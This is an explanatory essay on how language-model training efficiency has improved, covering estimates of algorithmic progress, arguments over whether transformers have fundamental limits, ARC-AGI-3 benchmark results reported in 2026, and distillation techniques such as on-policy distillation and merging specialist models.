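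That share for compute is probably too high. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and the estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP comes from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models. It is 40 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that Bengio and colleagues think the largest training runs had passed by 2025. If GPT-4.5 used 10²⁶ FLOP instead, compute would have grown about 130-fold and contributed 1.7 of the 2.5. An overestimate would explain the large negative model term, though GPT-4.5 may instead have been inefficient. The slope was also lower among the larger models from major developers, at 0.47 instead of 0.79, which would reduce compute's contribution to 1.7 even with 5,000-fold growth. Compute remains the largest factor under either change, as it did when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates.

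Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of these differences come from data, including text generated by stronger models, whose compute is not counted in these estimates.

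These advantages matter most for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a corrected score of at least 15 percent fell 50-fold. Company-specific methods and shared progress contributed about equally to that drop. The study leaves out reasoning models, so it doesn't measure how much reinforcement learning added.

### GPT-2's performance for $73

Cost comparisons add the price of chips and the skill with which engineers use them. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses the example of nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, or about $43,000. Training nanochat took three hours on eight newer chips and cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes's guess at the breakdown is:

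6 (hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (data) = 600

Optimisation here means making the chips finish the same calculation sooner, for example by moving less data in and out of memory. It saves money but doesn't reduce the number of FLOP. Excluding optimisation and cheaper hardware leaves a 40-fold gain over seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. This is close to the 1.57-fold a year from the experiment with recipes and datasets, but the agreement is weak support because only the 600-fold total comes from actual costs. A split of 10-fold for algorithms and 4-fold for data would fit equally well.

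Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and its correct scaling, better learning algorithms have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. A reply titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that the Muon optimizer alone is worth a factor of two, though a poorly tuned baseline probably inflated that figure. The reply also cites Gopher as a counterexample, because it matched two other model families on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of their compute, without distillation or data aimed at the test. But Gopher is two years older than the models it matched, so the comparison shows how much developers differ and is only weak evidence about progress over time.

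### Rival yearly rates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that new ideas were making training about four times as efficient each year. Seven years at that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain. Byrnes finds even 3,000-fold implausible and suspects double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent until its engineers restore it. Someone might then count the recovery as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency and also count all the new chips as growth in compute. But Amodei was guessing the current rate, and earlier rates may have been lower. His figure also includes better use of hardware, and may include data, as well as learning algorithms, so Byrnes's 30 percent doesn't directly contradict it.

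Estimates based on benchmarks tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many tests into one scale and finds that developers need about six times less compute each year for the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a level of capability that a model has already reached. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from AI.)

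| Source | Yearly gain | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and datasets, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | Easy benchmarks, small training runs |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Loss, extrapolated to large runs |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 | Loss on standard texts |
| Amodei | 4 | New ideas, including better use of chips |
| Epoch AI, combined benchmarks | 6 | Frontier models, mostly pretraining |
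| Ho's best guess | 10 | All training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 60 | Catching up with an existing capability |

A comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that the estimate depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The next model to match an inefficient one will look like a breakthrough even if its methods are ordinary. The 60× figure may describe how quickly others can catch up with such a model, but it overstates how quickly the best methods improve.

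*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that open models became 3.22 times cheaper to use each year at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes attributes this gain mainly to distillation, so it may not support the threefold estimates for training, though the figures are similar.

In Epoch AI's essay, Ho's best guess is tenfold progress a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. This is higher than the 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training. Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce such a rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold yearly progress would make it nearly a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not that different. Ho attributes much of the gain to better data and to a few older inventions whose advantage grows with compute.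 Data seems the better explanation for the most recent gains, because models kept improving in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute.

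## Whether transformers have limits that scaling cannot remove

If better data explains much recent progress, transformers may be poor learners, and developers may have made up for it with an enormous amount of text. This suspicion is central to the case for replacing transformers. Critics also argue that they can't learn after release, can't do enough calculation in one pass, and lack a proper model of the world.

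A "limit" can mean that transformers can't do something at any size, or that they can do it only at a higher cost than a better design would. Developers can pay a higher cost, and may find it worthwhile if the model then serves millions of customers, so only the first kind of limit would force them to look for a replacement.

### The critics, their opponents and their money

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, is the best-known sceptic of pure scaling. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He doubted that 100 times more scale would transform what models can do, because they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

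Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and probably has the better career. He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). He thinks people learn by some principle that machine learning does not yet use, though he said he could not discuss his ideas about it freely. He did not blame attention or any other part of the transformer.

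Jerry Tworek came to a similar view at OpenAI, where he had expected reinforcement learning to lead to human-level AI by 2025. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he saw test scores climb while reliability in real work lagged. He attributes this to researchers designing the training tasks and the tests around the same skills. Tworek has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. They want a new architecture but don't insist on discarding the transformer completely.

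Pathway's model reasons in internal states instead of words. The company's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, told Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026) that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence.

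Other researchers expect current methods to be enough for most purposes. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic told Patel in 2025 that existing algorithms could automate most office work if developers collected enough of the right data.

Nearly everyone quoted here has money at stake. Sutskever's company had raised $3 billion by the time of the interview, and Tworek, Anil, Stamirowska and LeCun all run or have founded companies that bet on a different approach. OpenAI and Anthropic have staked far more on current methods and need investors to believe in those methods. These interests are a good reason to prefer measurements to predictions, though they don't make either side wrong.

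### Learning from too much text

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, Patel argues that AI models train on far more data than people learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is right for a model trained on 200 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion, about 165,000 times the human figure.

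He finds the same pattern in practical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of watching the world. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would try it once or twice.

A common reply is that a bigger network would need less text, since the brain has about 100 trillion connections and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Hoffmann's loss formula makes it possible to check. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, has a size penalty of 0.081 and a data penalty of 0.075. An infinitely large network would have no size penalty, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.156. The data penalty shrinks only slowly as text is added, in proportion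 to 1/D^0.3658, so letting it double saves a factor of about seven:

(0.156/0.075)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.4

An infinitely large network would still need about 190 billion training tokens, more than 900 times what a person takes in. Using the constants from Hoffmann's paper, Patel estimates that infinite size would cut the data needed about tenfold. That factor barely changes with scale as long as developers keep the penalties for limited model size and limited data in balance. If the formula holds that far beyond the models used to fit it, enlarging the network can't close the gap between the data a model needs and what a person takes in.

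Another reply is that evolution gave humans the equivalent of pretraining. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning, so comparing it with one lifetime is unfair. Patel answers that the genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold the terabytes of parameters in a leading model. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and goals for learning. The evolution argument also doesn't explain why a pretrained model needs so many expert examples for each new skill.

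Sutskever thinks evolution helps explain why people learn so quickly, but only for old skills such as vision. LeCun has pointed out how few hours people need to learn to drive, and Sutskever replies that human vision is so good that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them quickly too. Sutskever takes this as evidence that people have a better learning method than AI models do.

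Part of the gap exists because models learn a wider range of things than any one person does. Nobody who had read 200 million tokens could answer exam questions in 57 subjects or write in dozens of programming languages, but a model has to learn all of this to predict text from the whole internet. Sutskever grants that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but adds that "whatever they do know, they know much more deeply somehow". No one knows how much of the million-fold gap is due to breadth, because no one has measured how much text a model would need to learn only what one person knows.

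It's also unclear whether the transformer is what limits sample efficiency. The formula describes networks that learn through ordinary pretraining, and most proposed replacements learn the same way. Moonshot AI trained Kimi Linear, which uses linear attention in most layers, on 1.4 trillion tokens, as many as Chinchilla. Better sample efficiency may require a new training method more than a new network.

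Patel himself says the inefficiency may not matter much commercially. A person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but an AI developer pays to train a model once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. This works when many customers need the same skill, but less well for tasks that differ between workplaces.

### Learning after release

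Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before release, so the model doesn't permanently learn from its work. Tworek considers this the most basic flaw in current systems. When a model fails at something new, its developers have to collect examples and retrain it.

Models can already adapt in two ways. A user can put new information into the context, the text the model is currently working from. This works immediately and doesn't change the model's parameters, but the information is lost when the conversation ends or when software shortens the context. A developer can instead fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on new data. Fine-tuning lasts, but it takes many examples and can damage earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Tworek wants an architecture that learns how to learn, so that it can keep new experience without losing what it learned before.

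In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that people are useful because they can learn small tasks from a few corrections. He describes a dinner where a biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train for it. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody will pay for a separate training run for every such small task.

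Patel also takes developers' heavy spending on teaching models to use web browsers and Excel as evidence that models are not about to learn on the job, since the spending would then be pointless. He partly accepts a simpler explanation, that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of the model learn it separately. Some people expect AI researchers to be automated first and then to work out how models can learn on the job, but Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how learning works.

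Contexts have also become long enough to hold a good deal of experience. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a million tokens correspond to roughly a month of a person's waking hours, and a model can save notes for later sessions. That may be enough for the macrophage example, but it probably isn't enough for a job that takes years to master. It is also easier to record a rule in a note than visual judgement gained through practice.

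A developer could update a transformer's parameters every night. Forgetting, cost and the number of examples required make this difficult, as they do for other neural networks. Linear-attention layers update a memory as they process text, but the memory is small and normally starts empty for each new text. Patel expects gradual progress, with early versions of learning on the job soon and human-level versions 5 to 10 years after his December 2025 essay.

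### What one pass can compute

The clearest limits come from mathematical proofs. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a single pass through a transformer can do no more than a circuit of fixed depth whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. They assumed that the precision of the network's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The class of problems such circuits can solve is called TC⁰, and most theorists believe it excludes many tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

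Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time and then asks where each cup is. If TC⁰ is as limited as most theorists believe, every transformer with a fixed number of layers fails once the list of swaps is long enough, although adding layers lets it handle longer lists.

In practice, a transformer may fail only on very long lists of swaps. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take ten rounds and a million take 20. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, which is probably enough for any list of swaps it could read, though the model might not learn this method in training. No similar shortcut is known for following an arbitrary computer program through a long series of steps, so each step may need its own layer.

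Written reasoning removes the limit. A model that writes down the arrangement after every swap only has to apply one swap at a time, however long the list is. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers allowed enough written steps can solve every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

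By writing out its reasoning, a transformer can therefore solve problems that it can't solve in one pass, but this takes more computation. Tracking 1,000 swaps by writing five tokens after each would take Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, while a short computer program needs a few thousand operations. A model that can run code could write that program instead. Anil regards written reasoning as a patch for networks that are too shallow, because the model has to produce tokens one at a time and users wait longer for harder answers.

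Replacing attention doesn't necessarily remove the limit. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024 that state-space layers like Mamba's have the same limit in a single pass. The older LSTM doesn't, because it updates its memory with a full non-linear step at every token and can keep track of the cups as it reads. But a design that does more sequential calculation of this kind must give up some of the parallelism that made transformers efficient to scale. Looped networks and Pathway's internal reasoning both involve this trade-off.

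### World models

LeCun argues that a system that predicts words will never understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. Planning, in his view, requires a world model, which is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the consequences of possible actions. Text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching things. He would train systems largely on video and have them predict an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel.

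The best evidence for this view comes from robotics. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the hardware is good enough for useful work. AI systems still can't handle complex, open-ended tasks with such robots, even after millions of hours of demonstrations.

LeCun has pointed out that a young child takes in at least as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text, which would make children much less efficient learners than Patel's comparison suggests. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, but he doubts that this data explains human intelligence, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. If he is right, adding video might help robots without making models learn faster in general.

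LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time, just as small error rates add up over a long task. The argument assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and recover. Reasoning models often do, and in 2025 some wrote proofs that earned gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which would be unlikely if errors accumulated in this way. But these proofs don't require physical understanding, so they don't answer LeCun's main argument.

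### From under 1 percent to over 80

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, comes closest to testing these claims. Players have to work out what the controls do, the rules and how to win, and people solved all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the games avoid language and outside knowledge.

A model can complete levels of ARC-AGI-3 and still get a low score, because the test penalizes extra actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, when the test came out in March 2026, its scoring divided a skilled human's number of actions by the model's and squared the result. A model that took 100 actions where the human took 10 got 1 percent for that level. The best model scored only 0.37 percent.

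| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

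The May score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The last column shows how much depends on memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the developer's own features, it also keeps its private reasoning between moves and summarises older material when the text gets long. OpenAI had found in July that these features tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score with no change to the network (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that official scores use standard settings so that comparisons between companies are fair. Both have a point, but the higher score is the relevant one for judging what transformers can do at all.

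The results also bear on sample efficiency. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. So a model can now learn a new game from very little experience, even though it trained on vastly more text than a person ever sees. These scores don't reduce the gap Patel describes, which concerns training, but they are evidence against the idea that heavy training produces only memorised skills.

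Astra also built something like a world model. It worked out the rules of each game, invented a compact notation for the positions of objects, and planned sequences of moves. In separate runs where it could execute code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize concludes that Astra can infer how an unfamiliar environment works, but points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals. A kitchen has neither, so LeCun could accept these scores without giving up his argument.

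The models are still expensive to run. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Most of that $13 was for their time. At electricity prices, the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

### Small networks on the older puzzles

In the earlier ARC tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 percent on the private puzzles of the original test, ARC-AGI-1. Supporters of new architectures often cite the small networks that have done well on these tests.

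The best-known example is Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won the top paper award in ARC Prize's 2025 contest. It has about 7 million parameters and improves its answer by running the same two layers many times. It solved about 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of the harder ARC-AGI-2, more than several large language models of the time. But Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it only on puzzles of this kind, with many altered copies of each. The training data included the worked examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers it was scored on. The network can't do anything else, and the version that did best on ARC uses attention.

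Recursion doesn't seem to be essential either. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters and no recursion, trained from scratch on ARC data. It solved about 76 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2's. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip. Cognizant adapted the network to two-dimensional grids and made extra training examples by altering the originals. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. These results show that a specialist model can need very little compute when its task has a clear structure, but they are weak evidence about which architecture is best for a general model.

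### Why the scores can't name the cause

The jump on ARC-AGI-3 proves that some AI systems can do what earlier ones could not, but it doesn't prove that those systems are transformers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models. GPT-6 Astra might be a conventional transformer with better training, or contain the kind of new layer critics have been asking for.

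Claude Opus 5's record score has more than one possible explanation. The model reached 30.2 percent in July, up from the previous record of 7.8, and Anthropic didn't say how. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the test's format became public, so it could have collected examples from similar games or used such games for reinforcement learning. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It named the hidden rules of one familiar type of game before making a move, but did worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same kind, though the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

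On the unfamiliar games in Witness, Opus 5 also statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Of the three, only K3 has a published architecture, a hybrid that replaces most full attention. Nobody can tell whether that architecture helped without testing a full-attention version of K3 on the same games.

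## How one model is trained on another

In distillation, the student learns only from what the teacher produces, which can be probabilities, finished text, or scores for text the student has written. Developers can therefore distill even models whose designs are secret.

### Learning from probabilities

In ordinary pretraining, the target at each position is the one correct token. Hinton and colleagues replaced it with the teacher's full probability distribution, which also shows how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. In their example, an image classifier hardly ever mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

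Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and only four words could follow. The teacher gives each word a score z, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature T above 1 first makes the probabilities more even:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 86.7% | 65.7% |
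| Sydney | 4 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Melbourne | 2 | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| banana | −2 | 0.03% | 1.2% |

Suppose the student gives Canberra 70 percent and each of the other words 10 percent. At T = 1, training adjusts each of the student's scores in proportion to the target probability minus the student's. If the target is just the correct word, the push is +30 for Canberra and −10 for each of the others. If the target is the teacher's distribution, it is +17 for Canberra, +2 for Sydney, −8 for Melbourne and −10 for banana. From the teacher's distribution, the student can learn that Sydney is a reasonable mistake and banana isn't, which it can't learn from the correct word alone.

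The full loss mixes both targets. With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, it is:

loss = (1 − λ) × (−ln q_correct) + λ × T² × (−Σ_i p_i ln q_i)

The first term is the ordinary loss, at a temperature of 1. The second compares the two models' predictions, both at temperature T, and λ sets its weight. A higher temperature weakens the second term's training signal by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to compensate. With λ and T both at 1, the student above has a loss of 0.616. A perfect copy of the teacher would still have a loss of 0.444, because the teacher spreads its probability over more than one answer. The difference of about 0.17 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

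Hinton's team tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the team trained the smaller network to match the large one at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The team then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 87 percent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 percent after the team raised its default score for that digit, though they chose the size of the increase using the test images. The smaller network had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

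Language models seem to need less temperature adjustment. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, and leaving out the correct token made no clear difference. This is probably because the next word is often uncertain, whereas a digit classifier nearly always gives one digit almost all the probability, so the small probabilities of the others have to be magnified before they affect the student.

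### Learning from the teacher's text

In distillation from outputs, a developer gives the teacher a large set of prompts and collects its answers, often with the reasoning written out. The developer usually discards wrong answers, then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. DeepSeek used this method to transfer its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller Qwen and Llama models.

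The teacher's text doesn't include the probabilities it was sampled from. If the teacher completed the sentence about Australia 100 times, the student would get Canberra about 87 times, Sydney 12 times and Melbourne once or twice. Banana would appear about once in 3,400 attempts. In a long answer, almost every context is unique, so the student gets only one sample from each distribution. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that sampled text still leads to the same target on average. But sampled text carries much less information per token than the full probabilities.

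Developers who use someone else's commercial model usually have to train the student on the text that model produces. Interconnects' newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that commercial interfaces don't provide the probabilities needed for distillation in Hinton's sense. Companies have also begun to hide their models' reasoning, so only the final answer may be available for training. Even when the teacher's parameters are public, its token list may differ from the student's, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. Training on text avoids this problem and works between any two models.

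Training on a stronger model's text doesn't always help. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) trained instruction-following Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on other models' worked solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the Qwen2.5 models then did worse on five mathematics tests than they had before the training. The cause is still unknown, but the models may have forgotten earlier skills, or the solutions' style may not have suited them.

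### Learning from one's own mistakes

A teacher's text also contains few of the mistakes that a student makes. The student is trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own. An early mistake puts it in a situation that was absent from its training, where another mistake is more likely. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into.

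On-policy distillation therefore starts from the student's text:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, for each token, the probability it would have given that token at that point.
3. Each token gets a score, ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable. The student then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

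For a token to which the student gave a probability of 50 percent, the score is −2.30 if the teacher would have given it 5 percent and +0.59 if the teacher would have given it 90 percent. The average score over what the student writes is the negative of the KL divergence with the two models' roles exchanged. This "reverse" divergence penalises the student for writing things the teacher wouldn't write, but doesn't require it to cover everything the teacher might write, so a small model can settle on one good way of solving a problem.

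In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small Qwen model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan by doing arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The larger teacher model gave low scores to the phrases that started the wrong line of reasoning. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

The student, which takes less compute to run, generates the text. The teacher only computes probabilities for that text, which takes one forward pass and is easy to run in parallel. But the method needs the teacher's probabilities for text that another model generated, so in practice the teacher is the developer's own model or one with public parameters.

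### What it costs compared with reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Qwen team compared the methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from teachers' text. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the results:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from outputs | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
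| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores for a tenth of the chip time, not counting the time spent on training the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab then ran a similar experiment. It trained the 8-billion-parameter base model on teacher-written answers to 400,000 prompts, and the model scored 60 percent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70 percent. By extrapolation, reaching 70 percent with more teacher-written answers would have taken about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation used one-ninth of the compute this would have required if the answers already existed, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. These ratios depend on the extrapolation, and the score could have leveled off before reaching 70 percent.

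Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because it gives more feedback on each attempt. If a student model writes 10,000 tokens and is graded only on whether its answer is right, it receives at most one bit of information, which doesn't show where it went wrong. In distillation, a teacher model scores each of the 10,000 tokens.

To isolate this effect, Thinking Machines Lab improved a model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then used the improved model to teach a copy of the original. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps, and the copy reached the same level in fewer than 10. Because distillation also works with shorter texts and fewer attempts per step, the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall. In another run, a student nearly matched its teacher after 5,120 scored attempts at a single mathematics problem.

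The copy had an easier task, though, because reinforcement learning uses most of its compute trying out strategies until one works, whereas distillation only has to pass on the strategy that worked. Distillation can therefore copy a discovery with little compute, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to make one.

The teacher's scores also become less reliable as answers get longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that training became unstable at late tokens first and that the instability then spread to earlier ones. They doubt that the current method will suit very long reasoning or agent tasks.

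### Merging specialists

In 2026, many developers use on-policy distillation to combine models of the same size. Reinforcement learning in one field tends to erode skills learned in another, so developers train a separate specialist for each field and then distil them all into one student. According to the Hugging Face article *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the teachers and the student usually share a base model, and the teachers are useful for their specialisation rather than their size.

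*DeepSeek-V4* describes more than ten such teachers. DeepSeek had trained its previous model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, and it replaced that stage entirely with distillation. Nvidia also used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for safety and conversation. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve teachers with 250 billion parameters each. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding teachers doesn't increase the compute spent on scoring. The chips hold one teacher at a time.

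Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's distribution to use. Motif's team compares the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this makes training noisy and often unstable, so it compares them for all 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Storing all the teacher's probabilities would take too much memory, so DeepSeek stores the vector from the teacher's last layer and recalculates the probabilities when it needs them.

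*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores before and after merging:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT (mathematics competition) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

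The student matched or beat its best teacher on 8 of 12 tests, mostly by less than a point. But it gained only a third of the available improvement in web research, and its creative writing got worse. (The best teacher for writing was the student's own earlier version.)

On-policy distillation may not be necessary for merging specialist models. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned distillation on fixed text did equally well, and merging the specialists' parameters directly recovered most of the gains. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) adds that training on the specialists' correct answers can be nearly as good when the specialists haven't diverged much from the student.

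Distillation from an earlier version of a model can also restore abilities the model lost in later training. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18 to 36 percent but lowered its score for following instructions from 85 to 79 percent. Distillation from the original model then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83 percent and raised the document score further, to 41 percent. This is a partial remedy for catastrophic forgetting, one of the main obstacles to models that keep learning after release.

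### When a stronger teacher is worse

In experiments with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, Busbridge and colleagues found that a better teacher helps the student only up to a point, after which the student gets worse. This effect, called the capacity gap, occurs because the teacher's predictions become harder for the student to imitate as the teacher improves. The gap depends on how well each model can learn, which is affected by its training as well as its size.

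The capacity gap matters less in distillation from written reasoning. Earlier studies kept only the problems that both a weak and a strong teacher solved, which removed one of the strong teacher's main advantages. Kajitsuka and colleagues let each teacher supply all its correct solutions, and compared teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters on reasoning tasks. They saw signs of a capacity gap in 8 of the 11 tasks where distillation helped. But where the teachers differed greatly in skill, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples. These were mostly single runs on small test sets, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain.

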